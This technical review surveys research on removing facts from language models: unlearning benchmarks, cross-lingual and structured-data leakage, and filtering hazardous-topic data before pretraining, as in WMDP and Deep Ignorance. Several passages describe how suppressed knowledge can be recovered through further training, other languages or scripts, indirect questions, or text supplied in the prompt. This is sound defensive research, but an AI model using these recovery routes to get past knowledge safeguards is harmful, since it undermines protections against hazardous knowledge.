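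Replay is far more practical for fine-tuning data, because the developer can start from the pretrained model. On TOFU, replay is the same as retraining, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU in the DareU study.

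## Testing whether unlearned facts survive in other wordings

Replaying training produces a true reference model, but most unlearning methods only approximate one. After unlearning, a model may no longer output a fact in the wordings it was trained to forget but still output it in others. Experimenters can check for this by having the model unlearn a fact from one set of texts, then testing it with texts that word the fact differently. The result depends partly on how the model originally learned the fact.

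### One description or several

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) used invented facts so that they could control every text from which the models learned those facts. Their Eval-DU+ data set has 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, such as that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry. Their second data set, TOFU+, extends TOFU. They fine-tuned three small open models on either one description of each fact or three paraphrases of it, then made the models unlearn 100 of the 862 facts or 40 of TOFU's facts.

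They tried unlearning with gradient ascent and with the subtraction used in model state arithmetic. They computed the subtraction from the finished model instead of an earlier checkpoint. They ran each method with either one or three new wordings of each target fact, which makes four configurations. In an earlier version of the study, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) had six because they also tried unlearning from the exact training texts.

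The main tests used wordings that appeared in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning. Stronger unlearning makes the model lose more of the target facts but also more of the facts it should keep. The researchers therefore plotted the share of facts to keep that remained against the share of target facts that remained, and measured the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, and 1 would mean it loses the target facts without losing any it should keep. The table shows the score averaged over the four configurations.

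| Descriptions in the training data | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for every fact | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Three for target facts, one for retained | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| One for target facts, three for retained | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Three for every fact | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

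Paraphrasing every fact made unlearning more effective in all five columns, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. The six configurations in the earlier version gave a similar result. Training on paraphrases did at least as well as training on single descriptions in 44 of 48 comparisons.

In the middle rows of the table, paraphrasing only the retained facts helped about as much as paraphrasing everything, and sometimes more, while paraphrasing only the target facts made unlearning harder. The benefit of paraphrasing therefore seems to come mostly from making the retained facts more resistant to damage. Wu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that paraphrases lead a model to store knowledge in a more structured way, which makes single facts easier to target.

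Unlearning still severely damaged the model's knowledge of the retained facts. Even with paraphrased training, Llama-2's average probability for these facts was only 0.15 to 0.25 by the time its probability for the target facts had fallen to 0.1. Before unlearning, the model had scored 0.68 on new wordings.

### Why deletion and unlearning treat redundancy differently

These results seem to conflict with the idea that each extra statement of a fact makes it harder to remove. They agree with it in one respect, since paraphrasing only the target facts made unlearning harder in 19 of 20 comparisons. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. Llama-2 was trained for five passes through the data, so it trained 15 times on a fact with three descriptions and only five times on one with a single description.

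The rest of the conflict disappears once we separate how the model stores a fact from whether the developer has found all its sources. If a developer deletes documents and retrains, any document the search missed can teach the model the fact again. Unlearning changes the trained model without retraining it on the missed documents, so its success depends on whether a change made with one wording of the fact carries over to the others.

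An unlearned fact seems more likely to survive in other wordings if the model has learned more than a particular sentence. After training on single descriptions, Llama-2 gave the right answer an average probability of 0.95 in the training wording but only 0.47 in a new one. With three paraphrases, the averages were 0.92 and 0.68.

A developer may not need the original documents for this kind of unlearning. It may be enough to state the fact in several ways, whereas deletion requires finding every source. In the earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues got a better score with three new wordings than with the exact training texts in 12 of 16 comparisons.

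### Facts that share a passage

Most real documents state several facts, and a removal request may concern only one. Wu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on passages that combined all the facts about one person. Richard Perry's passage, for instance, gives his birthplace, job, wife and four children. The table shows the same score as before, again averaged over four configurations.

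| Training texts and target facts, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, individual facts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Passages, individual facts | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Passages, every fact about ten people | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Passages with one fact per sentence, individual facts | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

During unlearning, models trained on ordinary passages lost the facts they were meant to keep almost as fast as the target facts. Llama-2 knew the facts about as well after training on passages as after training on single descriptions (0.46 and 0.47 on new wordings), so weaker learning does not explain why unlearning worked much better after single descriptions.

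Wu and colleagues think a model learns the facts in a passage together because their wording overlaps. They cite earlier evidence that a model can attach everything in a biography to the person's name. If so, an update that weakens the link between Richard Perry and his son would also weaken the link between him and his job. The last two rows fit this explanation, since unlearning improved when the targets covered whole passages or when each fact had its own sentence. The study did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm the explanation.

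TOFU's standard forget sets contain every question about the chosen authors, and removing whole authors is easier than removing scattered facts. When Wu and colleagues trained models on one combined text per author, Llama-2 scored 0.60 on removing whole authors and 0.54 on removing scattered facts, while Qwen3 scored 0.53 and 0.47. Good results on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method can remove one fact about a person and keep the rest.

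### Frequent facts

In pretraining data, some facts appear thousands of times more often than others. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested how frequency affects unlearning by training four GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. A sixth of the biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute, such as each person's employer, using only questions and answers. They tested whether the models could still answer the questions and whether they could complete a sentence from the biography.

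In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the questions to below 20 percent for both frequent and infrequent biographies. But accuracy in completing biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent ones. Larger models could still complete more of the biographies while losing the ability to answer questions about them. Training the smallest model to reply "I don't know" barely affected its ability to complete biographies, which it still did with at least 98 percent accuracy.

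Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, an earlier OLMo model. They counted how often the two things in a fact appear close together in its pretraining data, and compared frequent facts with facts at least 100 times rarer. When unlearning caused a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot the frequent facts less than the rare ones. In some cases it stopped giving frequent facts as answers but still scored 99 percent or more on a true-or-false test of them.

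The invented biographies are the stronger evidence because the groups differed only in frequency, whereas real facts that appear often may also be simpler or have more links to other facts. Tests on *UNLamb*, a benchmark of 11,600 questions about real facts, gave a similar result. According to *The Silence of the Facts* (2026), popular facts were harder to remove from larger models, and removing them often erased related knowledge. Rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects.

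### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Most unlearning experiments first add the facts by fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearning these added facts with unlearning facts the model learned in pretraining. Its benchmark, DUET (also called DUAL), has 28,600 questions that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer. The paper estimates each fact's popularity from Wikipedia link counts.

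They made the model unlearn 482 of the most popular or least popular facts about cities. In one version, they first fine-tuned the model on the whole benchmark. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization at one learning rate. Wording match is the ROUGE-L score, and a second language model judged accuracy. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning.

| Model | Target facts | Wording match on targets | Judged accuracy on targets | Judged accuracy on retained facts |
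|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Rare | 0.69 to 0.45 | 0.58 to 0.35 | 0.84 to 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned first | Rare | 0.99 to 0.43 | 0.77 to 0.52 | 0.86 to 0.83 |
| Pretrained | Popular | 0.77 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.79 | 0.84 to 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned first | Popular | 0.94 to 0.36 | 0.86 to 0.28 | 0.86 to 0.68 |

Unlearning popular facts raised the pretrained model's wording match on them. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted like extra training on familiar facts. But judged accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so the higher wording match may partly reflect a change in how the model phrased its answers. By either measure, the model kept most of the popular facts.

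The effect of popularity was less consistent. After fine-tuning, Llama lost more popular facts than rare ones, with more damage to retained knowledge. Gemma-7B lost more rare facts under the same method. Its wording match fell from 0.97 to 0.30 on rare facts but only from 0.99 to 0.96 on popular ones. The results also varied with the learning rate, so they do not show that popular facts always survive.

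The advantage of fine-tuning first also depended on the fine-tuning method. The results above come from LoRA adapters, which leave the original parameters unchanged. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the same unlearning step left the wording match for popular facts at 0.997. At this learning rate, knowledge added through an adapter was much easier to remove than knowledge added by full fine-tuning.

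*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found further evidence that the source of a fact matters. In two models that process both images and text, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much more quickly than pretrained knowledge during unlearning. A method that works on facts about TOFU's invented authors may therefore do much worse on facts from pretraining.

### Suppression and erasure

Krishnan and colleagues found that their models could still complete biographies after unlearning had stopped them from answering questions about those biographies. Unlearning had suppressed one way of retrieving the facts without erasing them from the parameters.

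*ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether unlearned facts survive in other wordings by replacing direct questions that name a person or thing with indirect ones about what the model associates with it. After negative preference optimization, Qwen3-8B's score on direct questions fell from 0.31 to 0.11, but it still passed 65 percent of the indirect tests. Llama-3-8B passed only 35 percent, but its score on a separate check of general ability fell from 100 to 37 percent.

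A model may also infer an unlearned fact from others it retains. The FaithUn benchmark, described in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), therefore includes paraphrased questions and questions that require several steps of reasoning. One remedy is to unlearn some of the supporting facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared this with ordinary unlearning on Qwen3.5-27B, using 236 examples for each. Including supporting facts raised the forgetting score for all five methods, by 0.03 to 0.17, but in every case lowered the score for nearby knowledge that the model should have kept.

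Several studies have also found that unlearned knowledge can return after a little further training, even on harmless or apparently unrelated text. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, describes a controlled experiment in which image classifiers' accuracy on forgotten examples rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent after training on retained examples alone. This training did not include the forgotten examples, so much of the information needed to recognise them had probably remained in the parameters.

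Further training could teach a model to infer a fact it never knew, so a fact's return after such training does not always prove that unlearning failed. The experimenter should therefore give a retrained reference model the same further training, as Lee and colleagues did in their Korean experiment.

Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence, because a different question or another language might still recover it. Suppression may be acceptable when a developer controls access to the model and only wants to keep a fact out of ordinary answers. It protects much less when other people can train the model further.

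### Facts that the retained documents also state

An audit can wrongly report that unlearning failed when the model has kept a fact that the retained documents also state.

In *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters on MUSE's news articles. They used software to turn the forgotten articles into one knowledge graph and the retained articles into another. A knowledge graph is a network of facts that each connect two things. They removed the facts that appeared in both graphs, reducing the forgotten set from 24,763 facts to 16,912. A language model then wrote questions about the remaining facts.

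Excluding the shared facts reduced the number of questions from 126,224 to 69,609. Apparent failures fell by 71 to 73 percent when a failure was an answer containing all the words of the reference answer, and by 58 to 59 percent when it was an answer with the same meaning as the reference.

Some of this reduction comes from asking 45 percent fewer questions. But the excluded questions also had a failure rate about three times that of the remaining questions by the stricter measure, and about 1.75 times by the looser one. We would expect this if the retained articles were helping the model answer the excluded questions.

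The larger audit also found far more surviving knowledge than MUSE's own 100 questions did. By the looser measure, one version of negative preference optimization reduced the number of matching answers from 19 to 6 on MUSE's questions, but only from 23,605 to 21,571 on the 69,609 new ones. However, Jiang and colleagues did not report how a retrained model would do on the new questions. Llama-2 could have learned some of the answers in its original pretraining or guessed them from the question.

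The filter is also imperfect. In a manual check, only 76 percent of the facts extracted from the news articles were accurate. The filter relies on matching entries in the two graphs, so it can miss a shared fact that the software recorded differently in each. Some of the remaining failures could therefore have support in the retained articles.

Unlearning methods also have trouble with shared facts. The benchmark *DUSK* (2025) puts the same information in both the forget set and the retain set and counts losing it as an error. Tests of nine methods showed that they could damage this shared knowledge when used to remove information found only in the forget set.

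An audit should include questions about shared facts if the aim is to remove knowledge rather than data. The forget set should then also include the retained documents that state those facts.

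## Facts that survive in other languages, code and tables

After removal, a fact may remain in pages in other languages and in files that are not prose. A developer who removes every English sentence linking the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair could still leave the fact in a German article on the tower, a record in a JSON file of landmarks (JSON is a text format programs use to exchange labelled values) and a comment in the source code of a travel website. The model could learn the fact again from any of these if the developer retrains it.

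A developer who instead unlearns the English version of a fact could also weaken the German version if the model links the two internally. If the model learned them separately, the German version may be unaffected.

### Learning a fact in one language and using it in another

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a document in one language teaches a model about the same fact in another. They pretrained models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic or Russian, and inserted documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact had 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents in each language, so some facts appeared in only one of the two. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted a straight line to the results:

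$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B.$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of documents that state the fact in languages $A$ and $B$. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much a document in language $B$ helps in answering questions in language $A$, relative to a document in $A$.

For models with 360 million parameters, the ratio averaged 0.9 percent between English and Arabic and 1.9 percent between English and Russian. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 5.9 percent between English and Arabic. At that rate, 1,000 Arabic documents would help the larger model answer in English about as much as 59 English ones. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every document helps equally, when the first few raise accuracy most. Still, if a developer deleted all the English statements of a fact and retrained, a few Arabic copies would probably do little to restore the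 fact in English, though the model could still give it in Arabic.

Separate vocabularies seem to be a major cause. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, so the copies shared no tokens. No facts carried over between them. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order, the ratio between English and Arabic rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent in the smaller model.

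The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found more sharing between languages. Even with every Persian mention of a fact's subject removed from training, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9 percent of the facts it got right in English, compared with 27.5 percent for a model with no Persian training. Sharing was greater for subjects that the English text covered well. The figure was 41.5 percent for globally known subjects, which had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English corpus. It was 25.0 percent for subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which had a median of 284 mentions, and this was no better than without Persian training.

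*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), an observational study of OLMo-7B, found that recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, regardless of language, but that the model also recalled some rare facts in non-English languages through transfer from English. Transfer between languages can vary even between models trained on similar material. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), small models learned invented birth and death facts in synthetic languages, with some facts stated in only one language. One model eventually answered every question in the other language correctly, while another did not.

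A developer could not rely on deleting documents that mix languages to stop facts from crossing between languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing all such documents, about 2 percent of the corpus, lowered translation quality by 56 percent but barely changed question answering across languages. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing text that switches between languages weakened the match between a model's internal states for English sentences and their translations, from 0.66 to 0.43, but a weaker match does not necessarily stop facts from crossing.

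### A benchmark of 174 languages

Most of the evidence on removal across languages comes from unlearning applied to finished models. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which covers 174 combinations of language and script. The researchers translated TOFU's questions about invented authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of three small open models in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. For each one, they also fine-tuned a reference model without the questions about the authors to be forgotten.

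They then unlearned those authors in the language of fine-tuning, stopping once the probability of the right answer had fallen at least 95 percent of the way to the reference model's. For every other language, they calculated how much access to the facts remained:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}-p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}-p_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Each $p$ is the average probability a model assigns to the right answers. $R$ is 0 if the unlearned model matches the reference and 1 if unlearning had no effect. The table gives the share removed, $1-R$, for three methods. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimization, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

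| Method | Removed in the fine-tuning language | Removed when only the question is in another language | Removed when question and answer are in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

Across the whole benchmark, fewer than 20 percent of the alternative language routes were closed as fully as the route in the language used for unlearning. That figure is lower than GradDiff's 71 percent, probably because it uses a stricter standard than 90 percent removal. GradDiff's average is also above 100 percent, meaning it pushed the right answers below their level in the reference model. Some of its apparent success is therefore the overshooting that gradient ascent often causes.

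The remaining access is measured as a share of what the model could do in each language before unlearning, which was often little. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.82 in the fine-tuning language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by only 0.09 when both question and answer were. Asking in French for an answer in the fine-tuning language is therefore a more serious test than using French throughout.

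Much more survived when the models had learned the facts in several languages. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned nine more models on the same facts, each in six languages, then applied SimNPO in only one. English was the best language to use for eight of the nine, but it left 64 to 77 percent of the access in the other five languages. In the models fine-tuned in one language, SimNPO left about 18 percent in the other languages. A fact seems much harder to remove from a language in which the model was trained on it than from one in which the model can recall it only because it learned it in another. Models are usually trained on widely reported facts in several languages.

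### Where the multilingual studies agree and differ

Three other studies fine-tuned models on invented facts and then unlearned some of them, but with different combinations of languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) both used translations of TOFU. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used its own similar set of 3,800 questions.

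| Study | Languages tested | Languages in which the model learned the facts | Languages used for unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skow and colleagues | 174 | One in the main test, six in another | One in the main test, one to six in another |
| Farashah and colleagues | 10 | All ten | One |
| Hwang and colleagues | 10 | Eight | The same eight |
| Xiang and colleagues | 5 | One in the main test | One |

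Two of the studies tested directly whether unlearning carries over better between related languages, and both found that it does. Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in German, then made it unlearn them in another language. Unlearning in English lowered the model's German score by 41 points out of 100, compared with 8 points for Turkish, which shares the Latin script but is unrelated to German, and 3 for Chinese. Farashah and colleagues compared their results with databases of language features and found that similar grammar predicted the spread of forgetting better than similar sounds. But the correlation with grammar was only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammar explains at most about a sixth of the variation.

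A fact unlearned in one script can survive in another script of the same language. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For one question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 in the usual Hindi script. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that unlearning in Hindi written in Latin letters still carried over to Hindi script better than unlearning in English did.

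The studies disagree about which languages are best to unlearn in. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning spread furthest to other languages when it was done in languages with plenty of pretraining text, such as English and Chinese. Lizzo and Heck also found English more effective than the other languages they tried. But in the experiment by Farashah and colleagues, unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the right English answers to 20 percent of its earlier level, while unlearning in English cut that of the right Russian answers only to 38 percent. Unlearning in English harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text less than unlearning in any other language, so some of the apparent forgetting after unlearning in other languages could be a broader loss of ability.

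The two studies also differ on how far forgetting spreads. Farashah and colleagues conclude that it stays mostly within one language, while Xiang and colleagues found some large effects in other languages. For example, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score of a model taught in Turkish by 55 points, even though that model could answer only 11 percent of the questions in English. Part of the difference probably comes from how the models learned the facts. A model taught in all ten languages can learn a separate version of each fact in each language, and unlearning one version doesn't necessarily affect the others.

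Hwang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to unlearn the facts in every language in which the model learned them. Their Knowledge Persistence Score takes the facts that the model no longer gives in one language and measures what share it still gives correctly in others. After negative preference optimization in eight languages at once, the score averaged 0.15 among those eight when they unlearned 1 percent of the facts and 0.37 when they unlearned 3 percent. In Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had used for neither teaching nor unlearning, the averages were 0.10 and 0.12. The model had presumably learned fewer of the facts in those two languages, which would lower the scores even if unlearning worked no better there.

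Unlearning in more languages also does more damage. After unlearning in English alone, the six-language models of Skow and colleagues still fully disclosed 55 percent of the answers, averaged over the six languages. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14 percent but raised the share of answers that were gibberish from 3 to 17 percent. With the best choice of three languages, 20 percent of answers were fully disclosed and 13 percent were gibberish. They also developed a way to choose the three languages in advance, by comparing how the model represents harmless questions in each language. Compared with the average choice, this method lowered the remaining access by 8 to 27 percent on invented authors, but by only 3 to 6 percent on real news articles with human translations.

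Unlearning can also remove knowledge that should be kept. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) paired each topic to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton. A model could do nearly as well as before on a general multilingual test while losing much of its knowledge of the similar topic. Forgetting was incomplete when the aim was to remove facts in every language, and it spread too far when the aim was to remove them in only one.

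Even when forgetting reached another language, the knowledge was often suppressed rather than erased. Xiang and colleagues made a model unlearn facts about a separate group of authors and recorded the average change in its internal states. They then subtracted this change from the internal states of the original unlearned model while it was answering. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in one model and 90 percent in another, without further training on the forgotten facts. A correction computed from English questions also worked in the other languages.

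In all of these unlearning studies, researchers added the facts by fine-tuning, mostly as translated questions and answers. The studies therefore do not show what happens when a developer deletes a fact's documents in one language and pretrains the model again. Gaber and colleagues' results are a better guide to that, because some of their facts had no documents in the test language.

### Records, tables and source code

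There is much less evidence on structured data, because nearly all the removal experiments described so far used prose or question-and-answer pairs. The closest case is the benchmark that tests attribution methods on made-up functions. Its documents included cheat sheets and annotated software tests, but it was designed to compare tracing methods, so it does not measure separately how much the model learned from each style of document.

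A filter built for prose could miss a fact stored as structured data. Suppose a database of landmarks has three tables. One gives the Space Needle the number 17, another gives the 1962 World's Fair the number 4, and a third, headed "built for", contains the row "17, 4". Together the tables record that the Space Needle was built for the fair, but no row names both. A filter that deletes sentences containing both names would miss all three tables. A filter that searches whole documents would catch them only if they are in the same file.

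The filter in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* split any sentence longer than 300 characters into pieces before searching it. This is reasonable for prose, but in a long table row it could separate the tower's name from the fair and so miss the fact.

Source code can hide names from a word search. A programmer might write `SPACE_NEEDLE_OPENED = 1962`, and many search tools treat a string joined by underscores as a single word, so a search for "Space Needle" would miss it. Programs also often store dates as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so the tower's opening day, 21 April 1962, becomes −242956800.

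The work on separate vocabularies suggests that a model learns more from such records when they share tokens with ordinary text. A JSON record that spells out "Space Needle" and "1962 World's Fair" uses almost the same tokens as an English sentence, so it may act much like a paraphrase. The row "17, 4" shares none of the important words, and a model would have to combine three tables to use it. Records with full names are therefore probably a bigger concern for developers than numerical dumps. This is an inference from experiments on languages, and a direct test could prove it wrong.

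Unlearning could also leave a fact accessible in structured form, much as the models of Krishnan and colleagues could still complete biographies after unlearning. A model might refuse to answer a question about what the Space Needle was built for, yet fill in the answer in a half-finished JSON record. An audit can easily check this by giving the model the start of the record and measuring the probability it assigns to the right value.

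### Removing one form at a time

A controlled experiment would state each invented fact in prose, JSON and code, then remove one form at a time. An example is that the Halvern Tower was built for the Orlen Exposition. Any single fact could be unusually easy or hard to learn, so the experiment should use about 1,000 facts in ten groups of 100.

| Prose documents per fact | JSON documents per fact | Code documents per fact | What the group tests |
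|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Recall with nothing removed |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Whether the fact survives without prose |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | What removing JSON changes |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | What removing code changes |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | What prose teaches alone |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | What JSON teaches alone |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | What code teaches alone |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | How often the model guesses correctly |
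| 200 | 0 | 0 | Whether number matters more than form |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | The same, at the full number of documents |

All ten groups can go into one pretraining run, as in Gaber and colleagues' design. Repeating the run ten times, with every fact moved to a new group each time, would keep the choice of facts from affecting the comparison. The rest of the corpus has to include ordinary code and JSON, because a model that cannot read these formats would learn nothing from facts written in them.

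Developers need to test each fact with an English question, an unfinished JSON record and an unfinished line of code, because recall may well be strongest in the form the model trained on, as it is with languages. The second row of the table matters most for a developer who filters only prose. If the model answers English questions about the facts in that row much better than questions about facts with no documents, filtering prose is not enough.

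The documents would make up less than 1 percent of the training text for a 360-million-parameter model trained on about 7 billion tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter run took eight GPU-days, which scales down to about half a GPU-day for each of these runs, and all ten would cost a few hundred dollars. Researchers could also use the same models for two more tests. First, they could check which of the JSON and code documents a prose filter, BM25 and an influence score each find. Second, they could unlearn the facts in the first group using only prose, then compare the model's JSON and code completions for those facts with its completions for facts it had never trained on.

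## Filtering whole topics before pretraining

Topic filtering removes everything on a subject before training begins. The developer only has to recognise documents on the subject, without knowing which facts it contains or which documents state them. This avoids much of the work of removing facts one at a time, which requires anticipating every language and format in which each fact appears. Researchers have tested topic filtering mainly on hazardous knowledge, or on a harmless subject that stands in for it.

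### WMDP and proxy knowledge

It isn't safe to publish a list of dangerous facts to check whether a model knows them, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests proxy knowledge, meaning harmless or less harmful knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has roughly 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

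The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to, or is part of hazardous knowledge. A student who fails an algebra test almost certainly can't do calculus, but one who passes may never have studied calculus. Similarly, Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they don't take a high score as proof that it is dangerous.

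A model can also score well by guessing cleverly. Always choosing the longest option gives 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) dropped the 32 percent of these questions that three language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a harder format on 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. They measured the probability the model gave each answer separately and took the most probable one as its choice.

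### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text, and the final stage used 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked instructions. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions with the same total number of tokens.

The filter has up to two steps. First, a program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from biology papers collected for WMDP. It flags documents with at least two of these terms and leaves the rest in the training data. Second, a small classifier reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains proxy knowledge. The developer can also skip the classifier and delete every flagged document, as the strong filter does. This filter removed 8.42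 percent of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36 percent of the documents in the final stage.

Even with both steps applied to all the data, building and running the filter took only 0.83 percent as many calculations as training the model. It took a larger share of the GPU time, occupying 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or nearly a fifth of the roughly 650 GPU-days needed to train one model. This is presumably because the word search runs on ordinary processors while the GPUs sit idle. But a developer has to filter a corpus only once and can then train many models on it.

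The table gives accuracy in percent. The general score averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, harder format | MMLU | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
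| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

In the harder format, every filtered model scored about as well as random guessing. With the options shown, filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, but some probably comes from real knowledge. The general score fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose with the others, mostly because of one reading test. MMLU fell by up to 1.8 points. There was only one model for each filter, so differences this small could be due to chance.

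The filter may also suit this benchmark better than it suits the subject as a whole, because its word list comes from a collection of papers that includes those used to write the questions. Even the unfiltered model was weak, answering 53 percent of all the biology questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A stronger model might have learned more from whatever the filter missed.

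Unlearned knowledge often comes back after a little further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. They add that this is not very much in absolute terms. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' proxy knowledge unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on unwanted text. This is good evidence that filtering prevents learning, whereas circuit breaking mostly suppresses what the model has already learned.

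### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering a topic out of the pretraining data keeps a model from learning facts about it, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. For example, a model that has never seen the words "Space Needle" can answer a question about when the tower was built if the user pastes in a page about it, because finding an answer in a passage is a general skill that the model learns from all kinds of text.

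O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using it, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. But no combination of methods held up when models were both trained further and given text in the prompt.

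This weakness matters more for a model that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the same pages without the model. The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because it could train one filtered model and connect it to a database on the restricted subject only for users it trusts.

### Why a broad filter tolerates repetition

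The earlier invented example had twenty documents, each with a 30 percent chance of teaching a fact. If a search has a 50 percent chance of finding each document, the retrained model still has a 0.96 probability of recalling the fact. In tests on labelled documents, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* found 98 percent of those with proxy knowledge. A filter with that success rate would lower the probability in the example to 0.11.

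A topic filter can find so many documents because it searches for the vocabulary of a subject instead of the wording of a fact. Paraphrases tend to use the same technical terms, and so do documents that state only half of a fact and leave the model to infer the rest. In the partial reruns of OLMo 2's pretraining, only removing documents that mentioned either entity stopped the model from learning the facts. A topic filter is similarly broad, but it covers a whole subject at once, so it removes less text per fact.

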